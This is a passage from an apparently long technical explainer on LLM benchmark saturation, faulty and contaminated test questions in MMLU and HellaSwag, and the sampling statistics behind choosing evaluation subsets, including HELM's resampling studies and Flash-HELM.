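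HellaSwag has stayed in use longer among open models. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) cites its use in the reports on Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.

### Hugging Face's replacement leaderboard

Hugging Face gave two reasons besides saturation for replacing its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024. Some newer models showed signs of having trained on test questions, and some benchmarks contained errors. Its examples of leaked tests were GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), parts of which had ended up in datasets for instruction training. Its main example of a benchmark with errors was MMLU.

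MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU. The other five new tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA), long reasoning puzzles (MuSR), the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics (MATH), formatting instructions (IFEval) and 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench. None of these five was a direct replacement for HellaSwag.

Hugging Face also rescaled the scores so that random guessing earned zero:

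normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

A raw score of 25% on a four-option test therefore became 0. On the new scale, Qwen2-72B-Instruct led with an average of 43.0, followed by Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.7. The top scores were again well below the maximum, with a clear gap between the top two models.

The leaderboard's second version lasted nine months. tairc reports in *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* that Hugging Face had to rescore 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had rejected correct mathematics answers over their formatting. The average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The next month, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an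 archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

Benchmark pages on Hugging Face have been able to host leaderboards since February 2026. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that these pages collect scores automatically from the models' pages. Anyone can submit a result, and a badge marks those that others can reproduce. The old leaderboard ran every model itself with the same prompts, which made its results easier to compare.

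### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Most came from 61 reports that major developers published between 2022 and 2025. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

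They measure saturation with an index based on the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, written as fractions, on a benchmark of n questions:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

index = exp( −[(s₁ − s₅)/SE]² )

SE is a standard error for the gap between the two models. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with SE, and 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

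The count of 29 depends heavily on the √n in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This makes MMLU's 14,042 questions count as 118. If the best model scored 92% on MMLU and the fifth 90%, the index would be 0.75, which counts as high saturation. With the usual formula, the same gap would be almost six standard errors wide and the index would be practically zero. On MATH-500, a 500-question mathematics test where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, switching to the usual formula lowers the index from 0.92 to 0.14.

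When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated remained similar (a rank correlation of 0.92). Their finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than their ranking.

The index also does not test the second condition, because it treats the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index value of 0.99 although the leading models score only about 79% on it. A new kind of model could spread those scores out again.

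Benchmark age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five, though this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, since a larger n shrinks SE. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with written answers. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference either, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive.

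### Mastery and wrong answers in the key

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as good news when it results from models learning the material. Such learning probably explains much of the rise in MMLU scores. When Hugging Face compared its old and new leaderboards, models with high MMLU scores also tended to do well on GPQA, a separate set of science questions. Memorised MMLU answers alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

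Even a model that had mastered every subject could not score 100% on MMLU, because some of the official answers are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, and released the 5,700 annotated questions as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of these had some fault. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, or about 900 of the 14,042 in the test set.

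"Are We Done with MMLU?" sorts the faults in MMLU's questions into five types: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, and a wrong answer in the key. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions checked. In college chemistry, software had sometimes split a multi-line question, turned its last part into option A and dropped the original option D. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

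Suppose a model answers a fraction a of the sound questions correctly and matches the key on a fraction q of the faulty ones. Its score is then

score = 0.935a + 0.065q

A model that answered every sound question correctly (a = 1) would score 93.5% if it never matched a faulty key and 95.1% if it matched a quarter of them, as random guessing would. O1's score of 91.8% is consistent with 91% to 98% on the sound questions. Two models that are equally good on the sound questions could differ by 6.5 points in their overall scores. The actual gap is probably smaller, because models can often infer what an unclear question means, but it could easily exceed the one or two points that separate leading models. Above about 90%, a higher MMLU score may come from more knowledge or from better agreement with a faulty key.

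Gema and colleagues also argue that faulty questions change rankings, but their evidence for this is thin. When they removed the faulty virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to a tie for first. However, it was 16th on HELM's much longer list of models, and tied for first in a comparison of only ten. Among those ten, it had ranked eighth before the questions were removed. On the 43 sound questions left, the best models answered 40 correctly and the worst 37, so the whole new ranking depends on a difference of three questions.

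The results are more reassuring for models in the middle of the range. *Think Twice* reports five-shot scores on MMLU and MMLU-Redux for nine base models, which score between 43% and 77% on MMLU and 0.5 to 2.5 points higher on MMLU-Redux. Only one of the 36 pairs changes order, and those two models were 0.2 points apart on MMLU. That gives a Kendall's tau of 0.94, even though MMLU-Redux has fewer than half the questions and weights all subjects equally.

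### Test questions in training data

Language models train on text from the web, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks are easy to find. Akhtar and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real benchmark questions far more accurately than they should have been able to. Another study found that including test questions in the training data raised scores markedly.

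Gema and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing models' scores on MMLU's faulty and sound questions. A model that works out its answers should rarely match a wrong answer key, but in professional law and formal logic several models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. The law result is weak evidence of memorisation because many of the faulty questions don't specify US law, and a model that assumes it can still find the intended answer. The formal logic result is more suspicious because many of the official answers are wrong.

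HellaSwag is vulnerable to contamination even if its questions never leak, because much of its text comes from public WikiHow pages. Google's 2023 Gemini report gives Gemini Ultra a HellaSwag score of 87.8%. After a hundred extra training steps on web pages that matched HellaSwag's training set, the model scored 96.0%, though with a different number of examples in the prompt. Exposure to the source pages may add several points, more than the gap between most leading models.

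Leaked questions distort a ranking only if they help some models more than others. Outsiders can rarely check this, since most developers do not publish their training data.

### HellaSwag without the passage

Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening passage from HellaSwag's questions and had ten models choose from the endings alone. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. On 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the correct ending without the passage.

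The 68% overstates the problem, because the best-written ending can also be the best continuation. In that case, a model that uses the passage properly will choose the same ending as one that isn't given it. Accuracy is a better guide. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 87% with the passage and 65% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. The endings alone therefore account for 40 points above guessing, and the passage adds another 22.

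The endings give the answer away because an early GPT model wrote the false ones. Chizhov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to examine all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. The model flagged grammatical errors or typos in the false endings of 69% of the questions and in 24% of the true endings. In 85% of the questions, it rated at least one false ending as implausible whatever came before it. One of these endings was "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

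The length of the endings matters too. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, chose correctly 72% of the time when the true ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise.

Contamination could also explain how models answer correctly without the passage, but Chizhov and colleagues think it is not the main cause. Models often gave the same wrong answer with and without the passage, which memorised answers would not explain.

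Flawed questions also limit how high a model can be expected to score on HellaSwag. Gemini classified 8.0% of the questions as having more than one correct ending and 1.1% as having the wrong ending marked as best. If a perfect model picked the official answer on half of the ambiguous questions and none of the mislabeled ones, it would score about 95%. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the human volunteers all scored between 95% and 96%, so their remaining errors may be a poor measure of common sense.

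An early version of the paper, from April 2025, came with GoldenSwag, a cleaned set of about 1,500 HellaSwag questions. The later version offers a program for auditing benchmarks instead. Chizhov and colleagues now warn that strict filtering would remove most questions based on video captions and leave mainly WikiHow tutorials, which are too narrow a sample to test a model well. A cleaned set also has a different purpose from subsets meant to save computing time, which have to reproduce the effect of the bad endings to match HellaSwag scores accurately.

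### Questions that every model answers correctly

Saturation wastes computing time because a question that two models both answer correctly adds the same amount to both scores. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect their order:

difference in score = (questions only A gets right − questions only B gets right) / n

If model A scores 92% on MMLU and model B scores 91%, A misses 8% of the questions and B misses 9%. Even if they never miss the same question, both answer the same 83% correctly, or about 11,650 questions. If a reasoning model costs $280 per pass, at least $230 of that is spent on questions that cannot help rank the two. For models that score 60% and 59%, the minimum share that both answer correctly is only 19%.

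Removing questions that every model answers correctly doesn't change the models' ranking, but it spreads out their scores. If these made up 80% of the questions, the two models would score 60% and 55% on the rest. The five-point gap would look more convincing than the original one-point gap, but it would rest on the same answers, so the evidence for A's lead would be no stronger. Sampling theory covers how many questions it takes to establish a small gap.

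Whether a question is safe to remove depends on the models being compared, since a question that is trivial for o1 may still show a difference between two small models.

### Models below the ceiling

Most base models and small models are far from the ceiling. The base models in *Think Twice* score between 67% and 81% on HellaSwag, and their MMLU scores vary even more. The two benchmarks also measure different things. Two of the models are less than a point apart on HellaSwag (78.6% and 78.0%) but 22 points apart on MMLU (77.5% and 55.1%).

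Early in training, HellaSwag is the more useful of the two. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) compares five designs for models of about 1.7 billion parameters, each tested after 48 billion and 100 billion training tokens. Between checkpoints, every design gained 2.9 to 3.6 points on HellaSwag, with a standard error of about 0.5 on each score. One design led the others by more than four points at both checkpoints. The designs in third and fourth place swapped places, but they were less than half a point apart.

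MMLU provided almost no useful information in the same experiment. The final scores were all between 24.7% and 26.1%, and guessing gives 25%. One model reached 27.1% at the first checkpoint and fell to 25.6% at the second.

HellaSwag's flaws matter less when a developer is choosing between two designs. The developer wants to know which one is learning to predict text better, and a test that rewards spotting badly written endings can help with that. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag may still be useful to engineers, but they advise against using it alone to pick the best model or to measure common sense.

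### MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro was designed to restore the room for improvement that MMLU had lost. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page describes 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subjects, each with ten options, which cuts the expected score from guessing to 10%. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* explains that MMLU-Pro leaves out MMLU's trivial and faulty questions and adds ones that need more reasoning.

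MMLU-Pro scores are now about where MMLU scores were in 2025. In Artificial Analysis' independent tests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads with 89.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 89.5%. The six leading models compared in *DeepSeek-V4* score between 86.0% and 91.0%. Applying Akhtar and colleagues' formula to the top five gives an index of 0.42, or moderate saturation.

MMLU-Pro already does little to separate DeepSeek's models. The company tested a smaller and a larger version of V4, each in three modes with different amounts of reasoning. The smaller version scored between 83.0% and 86.4%, and the larger between 82.9% and 87.5%.

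MMLU-Pro is too hard for weak models. One base model in *Think Twice* scores 43.3% on five-shot MMLU but 14.2% on MMLU-Pro. On Hugging Face's normalised scale, that is 24 points on MMLU and 5 on MMLU-Pro, so MMLU leaves far more room to see whether such a model is getting worse.

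## What sampling theory says about subset size

An evaluator who draws a subset at random can use basic statistics to estimate the likely error before running any model. More sophisticated ways of choosing questions are worth the trouble only if they produce less error than a random subset of the same size.

### One model's score

Suppose a model answers a share p of a benchmark's questions correctly. A question drawn by chance then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n such questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error of the subset's score is the square root of the result:

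SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n ]

For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3.0 points with 100 questions, 0.95 points with 1,000 and 0.25 points with 14,042, the size of MMLU's test set. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so this model would usually score between 84% and 96% on a random subset of 100 questions.

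The formula assumes an endless supply of questions. When the evaluator draws n questions from a benchmark of N without repeats, the standard error shrinks by a factor that Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, include in their analysis of subsets:

√[ (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

The finite population correction reduces the standard error by less than half a per cent for 100 questions from MMLU and by 29% for half of MMLU. For all of MMLU, the error is zero. The precision of a small subset therefore depends almost entirely on how many questions it has, rather than on its share of the benchmark.

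Error bars based on the standard error are slightly too narrow for small subsets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated models with known accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The problem is most obvious near 100% accuracy. If a model answers all 100 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements they recommend, runs from 96.3% to 100% in that case.

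### Two models on the same questions

Let D be the gap in accuracy between models A and B on the full benchmark, and let d be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. On each question, the difference between their scores is:

- +1 if only A is right, which happens on a share (d + D)/2 of questions
- −1 if only B is right, on a share (d − D)/2
- 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

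The average difference is D. The average of its square is d, because both +1 and −1 square to 1. The variance per question is therefore d − D², and for a subset of n questions

variance of the measured gap = (d − D²)/n

Testing both models on the same questions helps because an unusually easy or hard sample moves both scores together and may leave their order unchanged. Ling and colleagues call this a common shift.

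This advantage disappears if the two models answer different subsets, since one may get easier questions. Suppose two models score 70% and 68%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. To rank them correctly 80% of the time, an evaluator needs about 350 shared questions, or about 760 separate questions for each model.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models question by question, known as paired analysis, and calls the gain in precision "free". Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain on 40 comparisons between open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The median comparison needed 2.15 times as many questions without pairing as with it.

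Pairing helps less when models get most questions wrong. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) tested six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, and they scored between 24% and 29%. Pairing reduced the standard error of the difference between two models' scores only from about 1.6 points to 1.3, probably because many right answers were lucky guesses, and two models rarely guess right on the same questions.

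### How many questions give the right order

For an 80% chance that the better model also leads on the subset, the gap has to be 0.84 times its standard error. This gives

n = 0.71 × (d − D²)/D²

The 80% threshold is a convention from experiment planning. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) also uses it when measuring how often subsets and full benchmarks agree.

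For two models that are 2 points apart and differ on 20% of the questions, the formula gives a subset of about 350 questions. Only about 70 of these affect the order, and on average the higher-scoring model wins 38.5 of them and the other wins 31.5. The subset works like a poll of 70 people in which the leading candidate has 55% support. The models tie on about 3% of random subsets, and the formula in effect counts half of these ties toward each order.

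If two stronger models are 0.5 points apart and differ on 8% of the questions, ranking them takes about 2,270 questions, or about 1,950 after the finite-set correction for MMLU. The table shows the chance of ranking each of the two pairs correctly with random subsets of MMLU.

| Questions drawn | 2 points apart, differing on 20% | 0.5 points apart, differing on 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 57% |
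| 350 | 80% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 72% |
| 1,950 | 98% | 80% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 94% |

With 100 questions, the chance of correctly ranking two models half a point apart is only slightly better than guessing. A random subset of 1,950 questions would usually rank them correctly, and because that is only 14% of MMLU, it could save a team most of its computing time.

An 80% chance of ordering each pair correctly is a modest standard for a whole leaderboard. If every pair had that chance, a fifth of the pairs would be swapped on average, and the expected Kendall's tau would be only 0.6. Real leaderboards usually do better because most of their pairs are further apart.

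### How often models differ

An evaluator rarely knows d in advance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, when two models have similar scores, the variance per question is roughly p(1 − p), the same as for a single model's score. This puts d at about 20% for models with 72% accuracy and 8% for models with 91%, the values used in the two examples above.

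Other data fit the rule only loosely. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), models that score above 60% on MMLU-Pro give different answers on 16% to 38% of its questions. d must be lower than that, because when two models give different wrong answers, they disagree but the gap between their scores doesn't change.

On HellaSwag, the rule can greatly overestimate d. Kotawala compared Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose scores differ by 0.46 points. The reported test result implies that exactly one of them was right on about 5.5% of the questions, while the rule would predict about 14%. One likely reason is that log-likelihood scoring adds no randomness to the answers, whereas many of Wang's results come from models that generate text. Closely related models also tend to make the same mistakes. An evaluator with question-level results for similar models should estimate d from those instead.

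### What saturation does to the sample size

As accuracy approaches 100%, d shrinks because both models make fewer errors, so a gap of a given size is easier to detect. By Wang's rule, ordering two models one point apart takes about 1,430 questions at 72% accuracy and 580 at 91%.

But D usually shrinks too. When D is small, the required number of questions is proportional to d/D², so it grows whenever D falls faster than the square root of d. Suppose two models are 2 points apart (D) and differ on 20% of the questions (d), and their successors make half as many errors of every kind. D falls to 1 point and d to 10%, and the required subset doubles from 350 questions to about 710. Between the two pairs in the table, D falls by a factor of 4 and d by a factor of 2.5, so the required number of questions rises by a factor of 4²/2.5, or 6.4.

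Leaving out questions that both models answer correctly would reverse some of this growth. If these questions made up 80% of MMLU, the half-point gap would become 2.5 points on the remaining 20%, and d would rise from 8% to 40%. A random sample from that 20% would need about 390 questions instead of 1,950. However, it is hard to know beforehand which questions a new model will answer correctly.

### What the full benchmark can resolve

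The discussion so far has treated a model's score on the full benchmark as its true score. Under log-likelihood scoring, a half-point gap on MMLU's 14,042 questions means that one model got about 70 more of them right. It is less certain that this model is better at the kind of question MMLU contains, because a different set of 14,042 questions of the same kind would have produced a different gap.

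Miller treats a benchmark as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the actual questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider supply "generalized accuracy". NIST, the US standards agency, notes in *New Report*, its summary of this work, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

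The distinction explains the two sample sizes for the half-point gap. Matching the order on the full MMLU takes 1,950 questions. Finding the better model on the wider supply takes 2,270 if the true gap there is also half a point, because the finite-set correction no longer applies. The two sources of error add up:

(d − D²)/n = (d − D²)(1/n − 1/N) + (d − D²)/N

The left side is the variance of the subset's gap around the true gap in skill. The first term on the right is the subset's error in matching the full benchmark (ignoring a negligible difference between N and N − 1), and the second is the full benchmark's own error. When d is 8%, the full MMLU's standard error on the gap is about 0.24 points. Even a well-chosen subset can't remove that uncertainty by matching the full benchmark more closely.

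If the true gap is half a point, a fresh set of 14,042 questions would put the models in the right order 98% of the time. Showing that the gap is real takes more questions. Miller's formula for planning an evaluation gives the number needed for a test that wrongly finds a difference between equal models 5% of the time and detects a real gap 80% of the time. The gap must be 2.8 standard errors for this, compared with 0.84 to put the models in the right order 80% of the time, so the test needs 11 times as many questions. Miller's example, a 3-point gap with a variance of 1/9 per question, needs 969 questions. With d at 8%, the half-point gap would need about 25,100, more than MMLU has, and the smallest gap that the full MMLU can detect by this standard is about 0.67 points.

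Kotawala applied the same standard to 40 comparisons from published leaderboards, on HellaSwag and three smaller benchmarks. Eleven did not meet it, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. The half-point HellaSwag gap was borderline even with 10,042 questions. Equal models would show a gap that large 4.9% of the time under one common test and 5.4% under another, and the usual limit is 5%.

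Among the ten leading models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small to rank the two models reliably. The number of questions needed depended on how often the models disagreed as well as on the size of the gap. A gap of 0.91 points needed about 4,600 questions, while one of 0.86 points needed about 13,100 because the models in that pair disagreed more often. An 80% chance of ranking each pair correctly would take only about 420 and 1,180 questions, respectively.

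Comparing many models also produces more false alarms. Mandujano Reyes found that 5 of the 15 pairs among his six models differed significantly when tested one at a time. After correcting for the number of tests, only 3 still did.

Sampling more questions brings a subset's score closer to the full MMLU score, but that score is still affected by the faulty questions that Gema and colleagues found.

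### Questions that come in groups

Some benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Groups cause no extra error when the evaluator draws individual questions at random from the whole benchmark and only wants to match its score. They matter when the evaluator draws whole groups, or wants to generalise to new passages or topics. With m questions from each group, the variance grows by a factor of about

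1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same group.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. A correlation of 0.74 between problems from the same template, estimated from separate questions, predicted a 2.8-fold increase, compared with the 3.5-fold increase measured on the held-out questions. Adding the finite-set correction raised the prediction to 3.49-fold, because the 100-template draws used up a large share of the available templates.

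The effect is much weaker when the items in a group are only loosely related. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of drawing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Grouped questions also make full benchmarks less informative than they look. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, so DROP gives about as much information as 1,030 unrelated questions.

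Kotawala made a similar adjustment for MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, and the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs rose from four to six. One of the two additional pairs was 6.6 points apart, but most of that gap came from a few subjects. The adjustment treats the 14 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, so someone who cares only about those 14 can leave it out.

### Asking the same question more than once

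Models that write out their answers add a second kind of noise, because their answers vary between attempts. If each of n questions gets K answers, the variance of the score is

(question variance + answer variance/K)/n

The finite-set correction reduces only the part of the error that comes from sampling questions. Even a full run gives a slightly different score when repeated, so a subset cannot match it exactly.

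Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes the answer variance twice the question variance. Averaging two answers per question then reduces the total variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Wang's measurements suggest that answer variance is often larger than question variance in practice too. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the smallest gap a paired comparison can detect is about 8 points with one answer per problem, and between 2 and 4 points when many answers are averaged.

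Repeating questions is still a poor use of a limited budget while unused questions remain. For a fixed total of nK answers, the answer noise is the same however the evaluator divides them, but the question noise falls as n grows. Repeating HumanEval's 164 problems makes sense because the benchmark has no others. With a subset of MMLU, the evaluator would do better to ask four times as many questions once each than to ask each question four times.

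## Resampling a finished evaluation: the HELM studies

Sampling theory gives the error of a score on a single set of questions. A ranking on a collection such as HELM also depends on which datasets the organisers include, which worked examples they put in the prompts and how they combine the results. Liang and colleagues acknowledged in the HELM paper that they lacked uniform evidence for the reliability of their measurements. Perlitz and colleagues at IBM Research looked for that evidence in HELM's finished results.

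### Redrawing the results

The HELM studies used the results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios, which contain about 40 smaller datasets and some 65,000 questions. The scenarios include HellaSwag and MMLU, though HELM uses only five of MMLU's 57 subjects. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over all scenarios.

Perlitz and colleagues asked how the ranking would have looked if HELM's designers had made other, equally reasonable choices. To test the choice of scenarios, they drew 16 at random from HELM's 16, allowing repeats, so some scenarios counted more than once and others dropped out. They recalculated the ranking, compared it with the original, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. This technique, called bootstrapping, can also be used to resample datasets or questions, and to draw smaller samples, such as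 ten questions per scenario.

Their reliability measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), summarises the 1,000 comparisons:

DIoR = lower end of the 95% interval for the agreement between original and redrawn results

The measure of agreement depends on the purpose: Kendall's tau for the whole ranking, the difference in mean win rate for the overall scores, and how often the top two models swap places for the choice of best model. Perlitz and colleagues repeated this last test five times, removing the top model each time, so that the result did not depend on a single pair.

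A small example with three models and three datasets shows how DIoR works. For simplicity, the example ranks the models by their mean scores.

| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 71 | 50 | 67 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 40 | 47 |

B overtakes A only if dataset 3 comes up at least twice in three draws, which has a probability of 7/27, or 26%. C always comes last. Tau is therefore 0.33 in 26% of the redraws and 1 in the rest, with an average of 0.83. The DIoR is 0.33, because the lower value of tau occurs too often to fall outside a 95% interval. An evaluator who gets only one draw has good reason to prefer this cautious figure to the average.

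Sampling with replacement imitates drawing a new sample from a larger pool, and Miller likewise assumes that a benchmark's questions come from a larger pool. Results therefore vary between samples even when each sample is as large as the full benchmark.

### Cutting questions or cutting datasets

HELM's choice of questions was highly reliable for the whole ranking and for the overall scores, but its choice of scenarios was not. Perlitz and colleagues conclude that HELM would quite likely have had a different ranking and winner with 16 other scenarios. Reliability fell sharply when they used fewer scenarios, and the results for individual datasets were similar. They therefore advise evaluators to save money by cutting questions and to keep all the datasets. They criticise BIG-bench Lite, a short version of BIG-bench, for doing the opposite. Stanford CRFM's own lighter collection, *HELM Lite*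 (2023), also makes some cuts of this kind, such as limiting the translation test to five source languages "for efficiency".

A simple calculation shows why datasets matter more. Suppose the gap between two models varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 10 points, and exactly one of the models is right on 30% of the questions. With S scenarios of n questions each, the variance of their average gap is roughly

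0.10²/S + 0.30/(S × n)

More questions per scenario reduce only the second term.

| Scenarios | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5.1 points |

In this example, 160 questions spread over 16 scenarios are as informative as 4,000 questions from four. The advice also holds for an evaluator who only wants to match the result on these 16 scenarios. Keeping all 16 with 50 questions each gives an error of about 1.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for running four in full.

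Hardy and colleagues estimated a similar benefit from spreading agent tasks over several benchmarks. *Position* examined pairs of models on Stanford's MMLU leaderboard and found that in a sizeable share of them, the model with the higher mean score lost on more than 40% of the tasks. A subset of a few MMLU subjects could therefore easily reverse the ranking of such a pair.

Perlitz and colleagues also question HELM's practice of grouping datasets into scenarios. When they counted every dataset separately, the error rate for the top pairs fell from 22% to 14%. Grouping is supposed to stop one skill from dominating the ranking, but they found that datasets in the same scenario agreed with each other no more than datasets from different scenarios did.

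That second finding is weak evidence against grouping. In the correlation matrix in Perlitz and colleagues' 2024 conference paper, Kendall's tau between the model rankings on pairs of MMLU subjects ranges from −0.03 to 0.25. Values so close to zero are surprising for models that differed so much in strength. Chance probably explains part of this, since these subjects have only about 100 questions each and many models of the time scored near the guessing level. The low agreement therefore does not show that the subjects test different skills.

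### Spreading prompts over questions

HELM asks every question three times, each time with a different set of worked examples, so 3,000 calls to a model cover only 1,000 questions. The same number of calls could cover up to 3,000 questions if each were asked once, with one of the three sets chosen at random.

In Perlitz and colleagues' comparison, the second method gave more reliable results and could save more than half of the computation without reducing reliability. As with repeated answers, new questions are a better use of the budget than repeats. With this method, however, evaluators can no longer tell how much a particular question or prompt contributed to the score.

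The comparison probably understates the benefit because HELM has only three prompts. If one suits a particular model, that model has an advantage on a third of the questions under either method. Writing a new prompt for every question would average out such advantages.

### How far the ranks move

A few questions per scenario are enough to sort the models into groups of about two to five whose members are hard to tell apart. With a few hundred questions, the groups shrink to about two models, and even the full HELM doesn't make them smaller.

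Models next to each other in the ranking often swap places when Perlitz and colleagues redraw all the questions. A quarter of the computation is enough to bring the average error rate below 5% for models two places apart, and a hundredth or less can be enough for models further apart. They conclude that "discussing the top model is pointless" in HELM's current state.

Stanford CRFM has turned these results into a guide, *Efficient Benchmarking*, for adding a model to the HELM Classic leaderboard cheaply. It gives the following trade-offs.

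| Questions per scenario | 95% interval for the rank | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±5 | 400-fold |
| 20 | ±4 | 200-fold |
| 50 | ±3 | 80-fold |
| 200 | ±2 | 20-fold |
| 1,000 | ±1 | 4-fold |
| All | ±1 | none |

The guide calls these intervals very conservative and says that no deviation in the experiments exceeded two ranks, whatever the number of questions. Perlitz and colleagues report slightly larger errors in their own text, from six ranks down to two.

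The fourfold reduction is the safest, since 1,000 questions per scenario give the same interval as the full run. The 400-fold reduction is less surprising than it looks, because ten questions per scenario still add up to 160 questions, and the 2022 models ranged from very weak to fairly strong. By the formula for random subsets, 160 questions would give the right order for two models 2 points apart about 71% of the time, if exactly one of the two models answers correctly on 20% of the questions.

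These savings do not carry over directly to a single benchmark such as MMLU. Ten questions from MMLU alone would be far too few, because there would be no other scenarios to average over. When Perlitz and colleagues analysed each dataset separately, they found that fewer questions were still enough, but some datasets gave much more stable results than others. They suggest using more questions where models are harder to distinguish.

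### Flash-HELM

Evaluators rarely need to know whether a weak model ranks 28th or 31st, but the difference between first and third place matters. Perlitz and colleagues therefore designed Flash-HELM, a procedure that roughly estimates a new model's rank from a few questions and adds more only if the model might rank near the top.

1. Run the model on 20 questions per scenario and find its rank among the models already on the leaderboard.
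2. Subtract the possible error at that sample size, which gives the best rank the model could plausibly have.
3. Stop if even that rank is low enough for a rough placement to be acceptable.
4. Otherwise repeat with 50 questions per scenario, then 200, then 1,000, then all of them.

With the intervals in Stanford's guide, the paper's rank tiers lead to these stopping points:

| Questions per scenario | Possible error | Stop if the best plausible rank is |
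|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 ranks | 20th or lower |
| 50 | 3 ranks | 10th or lower |
| 200 | 2 ranks | 5th or lower |
| 1,000 | 1 rank | 2nd or lower |

A model that ranks 30th after 20 questions per scenario could plausibly be 26th, so its test ends there. One that ranks 22nd could be 18th, so it goes on to 50 questions. If it then ranks 21st, it could still be 18th, but 50 questions are precise enough for that rank, so its test ends. A model that ranks sixth after 200 questions could be fourth, so it goes on to 1,000.

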